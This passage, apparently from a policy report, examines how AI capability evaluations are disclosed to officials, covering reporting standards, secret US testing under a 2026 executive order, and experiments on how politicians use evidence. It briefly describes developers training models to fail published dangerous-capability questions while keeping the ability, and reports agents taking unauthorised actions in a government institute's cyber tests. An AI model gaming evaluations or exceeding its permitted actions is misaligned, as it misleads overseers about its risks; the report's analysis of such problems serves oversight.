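Governments have started to write guidance too. The US centre sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these practices as voluntary. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of government institutes, published advice on similar tests in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. Earlier rules were vague, and only two of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined called for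 reports to disclose testers' access and resources.

### How much do published reports disclose?

Only one of these studies compares model reports with STREAM. It covers the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria it counts, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight more were only partly met by any report, and seven were not met at all. No report showed a sample question, fully described the elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

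Individual tests were documented less fully than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19. The scorers had helped to write STREAM, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The developers have since replaced all three models, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

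Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine features, from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 0.86. The reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30) and lowest on describing the testers' access and resources (0.35) and how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). None stated when its findings would become obsolete.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the work. The database consists largely of general benchmarks and may omit details that the original source gave, so this figure does not measure how many system cards disclose these settings. Scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark show why the settings matter, since three organisations reported results ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

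### What the interviewees wanted

Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and analysed eight of the interviews. They identified only one of the eight interviewees as working in government, and most of the other seven worked for outside evaluators. Two of those seven said that policymakers have little time or technical knowledge and read evaluation reports only at a high level. One was a policy researcher whose employer the paper does not name, and the other supported the running of evaluations. The government interviewee was one of four who wanted reports to prioritise different information for different readers.

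In the interviews for the Evaluation Cards paper, all the policy interviewees said that officials need clear takeaways because they do not have time to piece together technical details. These interviewees also wanted to know who had reported a result, especially whether it was the developer. Technical interviewees were more concerned with the settings needed to repeat a test. The paper lists 12 interviewees, although its abstract mentions ten. Four worked in government, but three of those ran evaluations or led a team that did. The fourth was a policy assistant in Europe.

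The two studies identify five government interviewees between them, at least three of whom test models or manage people who do. Evaluation Cards drew its interviewees from its researchers' own contacts, mostly in North America. The interviews are useful evidence of what evaluators and their close colleagues want, but weak evidence about ministers, regulators and prosecutors, who may want other things.

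### The costs of disclosure

Some details would help attackers. A full answer to a question about weapons could be dangerous in itself, and a prompt that got past a model's safeguards may work for anyone who copies it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out reporting guidelines for biological tests, many experts favoured publishing elicitation techniques, but there was no consensus. A compromise is to publish the general approach and the number of hours testers spent.

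Some experts consulted by the Forum want developers to disclose more when they report that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check that the testers tried hard enough. One drawback is that readers may learn to treat a vague report as a sign that the model is dangerous.

Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this would usually cause a false alarm. But a developer that wanted a low score could train its model to refuse the published questions without removing the dangerous ability. ISED recommends keeping some questions private. Evaluators disagree about how many, but ISED warns that only withholding a large share would substantially reduce the risk. The paper on item-level data argues that publication also helps honest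 developers remove test questions from their training data, and it accepts safeguards such as hidden questions, checks on who gets access and a delay before release. Hidden questions seem essential for dangerous-capability tests, since the other measures do little to stop a developer that wants to cheat.

Fuller reports also take time to write and read. An outside evaluator who has access to a model for less than a week may have to choose between running another test and describing the last one better. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the burden could be heaviest for small organisations. A developer that answered 28 questions about each of a dozen tests would produce 336 answers, too many for a minister to read.

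Developers can also treat completing a checklist as a goal in itself. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. STREAM measures only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks. But if developers decide for themselves what to disclose, they can omit whatever is inconvenient. The NTIA, a US government agency, argues in *AI System Disclosures* that standard, regular disclosure is more useful for holding companies to account.

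### Disclosure in layers

ISED and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend giving different readers different amounts of detail. For a dangerous-capability report, this could mean three documents.

| Document | Main readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | Ministers, legislators and their staff | The harm, the main result and its uncertainty, a comparison, the most important caveat and who did the test |
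| Full public report | Technical advisers, other evaluators and journalists | The complete account of the methods, with sample tasks and a list of omissions |
| Restricted annex | Government institutes, security agencies and the developer | Dangerous questions and answers, exact prompts and unfixed weaknesses |

A summary of the hypothetical test could read: "The model took over a simulated company network, with no active defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts. We cannot tell whether its true success rate is above the government's limit of 50%. It would probably do better with a larger token budget." Mentioning the lack of defenders in the same sentence as the result makes it harder to cite the result without that caveat. British ministers left out this caveat when they cited the AI Security Institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview.

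Some recipients of the annex need only part of it. The Forum would share detailed methods with a network of trusted researchers and agencies, but disclose a specific weakness only to those who can fix it or need to act on it. Others could learn of the weakness once it is fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months. Putting sensitive details in an annex, rather than keeping the whole result secret, lets the public know that the test took place and broadly what it found.

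Public readers still have to trust that the missing material supports the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show this material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about it. For example, the institute might confirm that the testers followed good elicitation practice. The statement is worth little if the institute had only a day to look or could not ask questions, so the institute should state what it examined. Someone who has read all three documents should also check that the summary is no more reassuring than the annex.

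### Does fuller disclosure increase uptake?

None of these proposals comes with evidence that officials are more likely to use a report that discloses more about its methods. The studies show that experts ask for such disclosure, and that some interviewees liked Evaluation Cards, a tool that organises it. A policy head at a non-profit said "it's huge" how much time the tool saved. The argument that item-level data would help policymakers is also untested.

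The closest evidence comes from medicine. In Kesselheim's experiment, American doctors read short summaries of how drug trials were conducted and rated rigorous trials much higher than weak ones. So trained readers can respond to a brief account of methods. But doctors learn to read trials, and most ministers have no equivalent training in AI tests.

Fuller disclosure could make officials less likely to use a report. A minister can act more easily on "30%" than on "somewhere between 7% and 65%", and may ignore the more honest report. If the single figure would have led the minister to declare the model safe, ignoring the report is the better outcome. A fair test of disclosure would therefore give officials a sound report and a flawed one, with and without an account of the methods, and measure whether the account made them trust the sound report more and the flawed one less.

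## Should findings be published or given to officials in confidence?

An evaluator could avoid the risks of disclosure by publishing nothing and briefing a few officials privately. The environmental cases do not cover private advice, so the best evidence on this choice comes from 2026. That year, the US government made much of its AI testing secret, while Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing some of its results.

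### What each route offers

A confidential briefing can cover things that no responsible evaluator would publish, such as an unfixed flaw in a bank's software or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. It can reach a minister within hours. The testers can tailor it to the decision the minister faces and answer questions on the spot.

A minister may also believe an intelligence agency more readily because it has secret sources. But outside experts can't check a secret test, so its mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected.

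A published report usually takes longer than a confidential briefing and has to omit the most sensitive evidence. But it can reach readers its writers didn't anticipate, such as an opposition legislator, a hospital regulator or a foreign government, and rival experts can check it for errors.

| | Confidential briefing | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | High for the official who receives it | Often lower for any one official, but it reaches many more |
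| Credibility | High with officials who trust the testers | Higher with sceptics if it survives their checks, lower if experts quarrel over it |
| Legitimacy | Low with people left out, once they learn of it | Higher with legislators, smaller companies and foreign governments |

These are predictions from the framework, not experimental results. An evaluator can also both inform officials in confidence and publish. Anthropic warned American officials privately about Claude Mythos Preview and published its report later.

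### The executive order, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 after the alarm over Mythos, created a mostly secret route. The text that the White House issued gave officials 60 days to set up this process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
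3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, so officials could see a model much more than a month before ordinary customers do. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR also notes that, after the May draft, the drafters added the commerce secretary, whose department runs the US centre for testing AI, to the list of people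 to consult.

The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to tell Congress or the public what they find.

Congress's own analysts had little information. In July, the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order did not define a covered frontier model. It also warned that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Legislators cannot judge how serious these gaps are without seeing the criteria.

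### The unreleased framework

Officials finished the framework, which sets the terms for developers taking part, by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that they would not say what was in it or who had seen it. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see details. A White House official told Axios that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

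The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft but reportedly had not seen the details of the final version before a White House meeting on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to opt in without a briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays critics' warning that Washington may be "quietly deciding who gets a head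 start in the AI race".

These complaints are about legitimacy, and they come from people who disagree about much else in AI policy. Stan describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the evaluation criteria or who the trusted partners are. Allied governments are in a similar position. When Axios asked whether any of them might qualify as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

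#### The records request

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the participants' names and the legal authority for the arrangement. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. The agencies produced nothing, and the group sued them on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

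Protect Democracy asked the court to speed up its request for records because they would be most valuable within weeks. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said a related programme needed. A framework released after that date would have been too late to inform the vote.

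The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, although the pages showed that two senior technology officials were involved. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

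The order bars officials from using the framework to require a licence, so Protect Democracy goes too far when it says the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. But a developer may doubt that the process is voluntary, since the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models by other means within weeks of signing the order. Publishing the terms would help outsiders judge whether developers have a real choice.

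### How good are the security reasons?

The administration has explained its secrecy only briefly in public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, reports growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order also provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection. Without these protections, a company might refuse to hand over an unreleased model.

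Governments have strong reasons to hide the test tasks, since publishing them could help attackers or let a developer train a model to fail them. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. A developer that knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it, but a developer that submits several models can estimate it anyway by comparing its own test results with the government's decisions about which models are covered. After a few rounds, the companies under review may know roughly where the threshold is, while legislators and smaller competitors still do not.

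Neither argument applies to the legal basis for the framework or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Officials may have a reason to withhold the partners' names, since a list could show attackers which organisations hold powerful models, but that reason does not extend to the criteria.

Secret testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could become targets for hackers.

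### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects to this arrangement, which is most dangerous when the agency makes a mistake in a developer's favour. Suppose the NSA allows too few tokens in its test, so a model that could take over a company's network fails to do so. The developer avoids a 30-day review and has no reason to complain, and nobody else knows the score. Developers would have every reason to object when the agency was too strict, so over time it would hear mainly about that kind of error and might relax a test that was already too lenient.

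The officials whom the NSA director must consult could catch some mistakes, but they work for the same president and may depend on the NSA's account of its own tests. The federation wants outside assessors, and it also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. NIST could publish the criteria even if every test remained secret, so this would be an easy improvement.

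### What happened to the US centre

The US centre, which is part of NIST, already tested models and published some of its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the centre would continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

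The centre also kept losing its leaders:

- In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was out after four days as director. A letter from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, notes that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.
- In July, his successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls this a resignation, while Khanna's letter also cites reports that the White House had forced him out.
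- Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head as well. The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). With so little money and no settled leadership, the centre might have published less even without an instruction to stop.

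#### The halt was not complete

A published report can be quick, at least when the testers limit it to a few tests. On 23 July, the centre and the British institute published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released the model and four days before its planned deadline for making the weights public. CAISI (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated corporate attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

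The centre, now called CAISSI, has since posted about another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and NIST is seeking comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies until February 2027. These publications give officials useful information about Chinese models and methods, but much less about the risks of individual American models. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since anyone can test a model with downloadable weights, whereas the centre may have promised an American developer confidentiality in return for access. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

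Foreign governments may still suspect the centre of favouritism. NIST says the centre's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the centre publishes only some of its findings, those governments have another reason to doubt that it would tell them about a dangerous American model.

#### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a letter on 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre, so he saw secret testing and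 public reports as compatible.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August. He asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why officials had blocked its reports. He also complained that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan.

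Khanna was able to quote the joint assessment in his letter three weeks after its release because the testers had put it online. He cited its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting cyberattacks, and asked what the department planned to do about it. As a member of the minority party, he probably would not have been included in a confidential briefing to the president's advisers. However, both he and Budd were already worried about Chinese AI, so their letters do not show that the reports changed their minds.

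#### Reporting to the White House

In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources for this were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political advisers could change or soften findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such powerful institutions.

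Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A finding sent directly to the president's staff may well have more effect than one that waits in the Commerce Department, especially after a year in which the centre lost two directors. The public evidence does not settle which view is right. No one has shown that the White House altered a finding, and the centre's budget has not increased since.

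The British case suggests that closeness to political leaders need not be a problem in itself. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became the institute's interim director. The institute still publishes, so outsiders can compare some of its findings with what ministers say. If the American centre reports to the White House and publishes little about American models, outsiders cannot check officials' statements in this way.

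### Britain's selected results

Britain's AI Security Institute does not publish everything. Its reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 named the models, while its trends report mostly pooled its results. In a later study of models with downloadable weights, the institute said it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the most capable such models in cybersecurity. It also cited internal tests from 2025. Such explanations help readers, but readers still cannot tell whether an unpublished result would have embarrassed a developer or a minister.

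Readers have more reason to trust an institute that reports its own failures, and AISI has published at least one result that embarrassed it. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents took unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, and explained that the institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters.

Publication seems to have helped the institute abroad. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that other countries were "extremely interested in working with us" after its evaluation of Mythos (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Kendall is not neutral, since the institute belongs to her department, but foreign governments had to know about the evaluation before they could seek lessons from it.

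The institute also works in private, and some of that work later becomes public. Transformer found that system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none that the American centre had. It also judged that the British institute had more influence across its own government. Publication may have contributed to this, but a budget eight times as large, steadier political support and close links with the National Cyber Security Centre may have too. The American centre could also have found flaws that the developers fixed without crediting it.

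### What outsiders cannot know about secret advice

A successful confidential briefing may leave no public trace, so a comparison based on known successes would be biased in favor of publication.

Suppose officials receive 50 confidential briefings and 50 published reports in a year, and act on 25 of the briefings and 10 of the reports. If outsiders learn of all ten actions that followed a report but only two of those that followed a briefing, publication will look five times as effective as briefing, when it was actually less than half as effective. Outsiders also can't see which briefings failed, so the same two visible successes could have come from a year in which officials ignored the other 48.

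The restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June shows how quickly a government can act on findings it does not publish. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained that officials feared users could get past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that few specifics were known. The evidence seems to have satisfied the officials who made the decision, but not the security experts who signed an open letter against it. Because the evidence was not public, outsiders could not tell whether the government had stopped a serious danger or overreacted to a weak test.

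Congress could learn more about confidential briefings without exposing dangerous details. Investigators with security clearances, for instance from the Government Accountability Office, could sample the briefings, record what each recommended and check what officials did over the following months. They could publish only the totals, including how often officials acted on the advice and how often later tests contradicted it.

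## How do officials respond to numbers, stories and demonstrations?

An evaluator can present the same test result as a percentage, a line on a graph, a story about an attack or a live demonstration. Researchers have run experiments with officials that bear on this choice, but almost all concern other subjects, such as taxes, schools and child abuse. One tested emails about AI policy, and none used a dangerous-capability report.

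### Do officials act on evidence at all?

Some officials act on research findings, at least when the policy is cheap. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention in 2016. They randomly chose 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor described the letters, summarised several trials in plain language and handed out a short brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

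When the researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 31.7% of the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so the average effect of an invitation was about four points.

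Some mayors may have acted just because they heard about the letters, and Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without the trial results would have worked as well. Circumstances also favoured adoption, since mayors wanted the revenue, the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and an association they trusted had organised the convention. An evaluator whose findings imply that a company should delay a profitable product will rarely have such favourable conditions.

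In another experiment, the same researchers asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial. On average, officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see it. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, though about a quarter of officials did not change theirs.

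Officials gave more weight to larger trials, but the extra weight was much smaller than statistics would justify. Under simple assumptions, including that trials differ in reliability only because of their size, if an official moves a fraction *w* of the way towards a trial's result, *w* / (1 − *w*) should rise in proportion to the number of participants. A trial in Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one in Jamaica, so an official who moves 20% of the way towards the Jamaican result should move 73% of the way towards the Colombian one. The officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high for the Colombian trial, which means the same official would move 31% of the way.

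If ministers resemble these mayors, they will treat 30 successes in 100 attempts as only slightly stronger evidence than 3 in 10, even though the extra 90 attempts greatly improve the estimate of what a model can do. An evaluator therefore has to explain what the larger test shows that the smaller one doesn't, for example that the model is very unlikely to succeed more than half the time.

### Good news and error bars

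*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much certain programmes, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment, and how likely each possible effect was. They then saw invented results from two studies and revised their estimates. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether they came with narrow error bars, wide ones or none.

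Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew the studies less well. Participants as a whole gave more weight to good news than to bad. In one analysis, they moved 17 percentage points further towards results that exceeded their expectations than towards results that fell short. Leaving out people who had moved away from the new result or beyond it reduced the gap to about 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

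Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the error bars, but this finding was weaker, and only one of its three main tests was significant. Vivalt and Coville estimated that the two habits together would lead someone who read six studies to think the programme about 9% more effective than the evidence justified, and to make their range of plausible effects 31% too narrow.

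It is hard to say what counts as good news in an AI evaluation, because a minister who wants economic growth may be glad to hear that a model is harmless, while one who wants new powers may be glad to hear that it is dangerous. The experiment gives evaluators a reason to find out what each reader hopes to hear, but it does not show that officials generally discount alarming results.

The error bars did affect how participants spent money. In another part of the experiment, 308 people divided a small real budget between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide error bars on the cash-transfer results gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the budget and research 5.7 points more. Officials who receive a very uncertain result from an AI evaluator may likewise pay for more tests. This helps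 if there is time for them, but it could delay precautions against a model already on sale.

How an evaluator expresses uncertainty may also matter. In a follow-up, online workers bid tokens for study results of varying precision. Vivalt and Coville compared the workers' average bids with those an ideal statistical reasoner would make.

| | Bid for the most precise result | Bid for the least precise result |
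|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Workers who saw a 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Workers who saw the equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

Workers were better at telling strong evidence from weak when they saw sample sizes, though they still distinguished between the two much less than they should have. They also bid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although both contain the same information. The workers were not officials, but their responses are a reason to write "3 of 10 attempts" before giving any interval.

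### When the data contradict a politician's views

Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence in a way that protects an existing belief. Researchers in Denmark looked for it in a 2014 survey completed by 954 city councillors, 39% of those invited. Some councillors saw figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools and had to say which school did better. To answer correctly, they had to convert the counts into percentages, which were 84% for one school and 75% for the other.

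When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three quarters of the councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures for a "public" and a "private" school, a distinction that divides Danish politicians, and their views strongly affected their answers. Across this test and a similar one on road maintenance, between 84% and 98% of councillors chose correctly when the answer strongly suited their views, compared with 38% to 61% when it strongly contradicted them.

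More evidence did not reduce the bias. In a further test, councillors received one, three or five sets of figures, all showing the same provider of medical rehabilitation doing better. When that was the private provider, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased, mainly because supporters became better at finding the answer they liked. When it was the public provider, the gap also grew, but not by enough to rule out chance. Politicians may be particularly hard to correct, since *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that they resisted attempts to reduce this bias more than the general public did.

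Hjort and colleagues found no such bias, on average, among Brazilian officials. This may be because few mayors have careers that depend on a particular view of how well early-childhood programmes work. If so, officials' responses to AI evaluations will depend on how partisan AI becomes. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and examines what can change that.

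AI reports often contain labels that could have the same effect as "public" and "private". The US centre's evaluation of DeepSeek compared "American" models with Chinese ones, and a reader with strong views on trade might skim the table for the winner they expect. An evaluator could show such a reader the scores for models A and B and ask which is easier to hijack before naming the developers. Nobody has shown that this works with AI results, but when the Danish councillors saw no labels, their political views made no clear difference to how they read the figures.

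### Emails about AI policy

The experiment closest to AI evaluation tested which emails would interest American state legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, almost every one in the country, sending each office one of six versions at random (*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, 2023).

The versions combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing the issue:

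- **A narrative** told a story, for example about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, or about growing competition between the United States and China.
- **Expert information** gave neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- **The control version** described the think tank and linked to its website.

Half the versions emphasised technological and economic competition, and half emphasised ethics and social effects. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar in December. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

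Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control version, and narratives by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two worked equally well. The competition and ethics frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators engaged more with both narratives and expert information in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

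The increases are relative to the control group. For example, if 5% of control offices had engaged, expert information would have raised the share to 6.4% and narratives to 6.7%. At those rates, an evaluator who contacted 100 offices would gain one or two readers.

Clicks and webinar attendance measure attention. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, although Schiff and Schiff call narratives "just as persuasive as expert information" in a summary for a general audience. An aide may have clicked out of curiosity, or an opponent may have wanted to know what the think tank was planning. Attention still matters because it is the first level of uptake, and a report that nobody opens cannot reach the others.

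The emails went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when many legislators had heard little about AI. By 2026, they were receiving far more messages about it, and a story about a faulty algorithm was no longer new. Both kinds of content did better in states with less experience with AI policy, so the effects might well be smaller today.

Stories that get equal attention can also lead to opposite policies. A legislator who clicks on a story about competition with China may conclude that American companies should move faster, while a legislator who clicks on one about a wrongful arrest may want to restrict them. An evaluator who chose between the stories by counting clicks would not learn which policy each one led legislators to favor.

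### Local costs, personal stories and repeated contact

Advisers often tell researchers to give politicians local figures and to mention money. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues tested this advice in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022) by emailing 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. One version of the email gave figures for the legislator's own state on how common the problem was and what it cost public services. The second left out the costs, and the third also replaced the state figures with national ones.

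| Version of the first email | All who opened it | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures with costs | 22.8% | 28.4% | 17.4% |
| National figures | 18.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |

Including costs led more Democrats to open the email but made almost no difference among Republicans. Emails with state figures but no costs had the lowest open rate, 14.9% overall, so local detail did not help by itself. Recipients saw only the subject line before opening the email, and Purtle and colleagues attribute the higher open rate for emails with costs to the subject line's mention of economic impact. Only about 3% of people clicked through to the policy brief, and the version they received made no difference.

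Purtle and colleagues sent every legislator in a state the same version of the email, so that legislators who work together would not compare different versions. Legislators from the same state tend to behave alike, which makes the trial closer to a comparison of 50 states than of 6,509 independent people. Once the researchers allowed for this, the effect of the costs was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the parties is worth testing again, but it does not justify writing separate Democratic and Republican versions of an evaluation report.

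Stories can also make officials less likely to engage. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials in which Penn State researchers emailed policymakers about drug and alcohol problems. Policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender told their own story, such as their experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. When the sender told somebody else's story, policymakers were less likely to open the email, reply or click. The researchers suspect that these messages seemed inauthentic.

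Plain writing can also work better than writing that tries to persuade. Researchers sent US policymakers a fact sheet on climate change in four trials, each with between 6,642 and 7,620 recipients. A plain message drew more clicks than messages that used emotional language, emphasised numbers or appealed to what others were doing. An AI tester could reasonably open an email by describing what surprised them when they watched a model attack a network, since that is their own experience, but inventing a victim might do more harm than good.

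Repeated contact can change what politicians say in public. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), researchers emailed up to 75 short research summaries to each of 3,034 state legislators on health committees over about a year during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another 1,016 legislators received none. The emails came from the scientists who had written the summaries, covered subjects that legislative staff had asked about, and offered to answer questions.

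Legislators who received the research summaries published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. Posts with technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, rose by 67%, but posts about creating or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. The researchers counted key phrases, so they could not tell whether politicians had understood the research or were using it to support opinions they already held. The trial also tested the summaries, their timing and the conversations that followed together, so the effect could have come from any of them.

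A researcher told the Niskanen Center about an experiment in which randomly chosen legislators received information on the likely effects of certain bills. The researcher estimated that talking to 20 of them had persuaded one to co-sponsor a bill. The effect was modest, but co-sponsoring a bill is much better evidence of influence than a click.

### The same result in six forms

None of these experiments compared the forms that AI evaluators commonly use. The differences between these forms are easiest to see with one invented result, in which a model takes over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

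| Form | What an official might hear | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | "It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts" | Whether a defended network would be harder |
| Human working time | "It did 20 hours of expert work" | The seven failures |
| Capability threshold | "It is below the danger level" | How close it came, and who set the level |
| Trend line | "This ability doubles every few months" | Whether the trend will last |
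| Live demonstration | "Watch it take over the network" | How many attempts came before |
| National-security framing | "A hostile state could use this" | Whether that state needs the model's help |

All six statements could be honest, yet the official in the second row would probably feel more urgency than the one in the third.

#### Human working time and METR's graph

The best-known measure of AI capability in human working time is METR's time-horizon graph, first published in March 2025. METR gives software tasks to AI models and to skilled people, and records how long the people take. It then estimates the task length at which each model would succeed half the time, and plots this "time horizon" against the model's release date. The line rises steeply, and a minister can grasp it in seconds, which is a large advantage over a table of benchmark scores.

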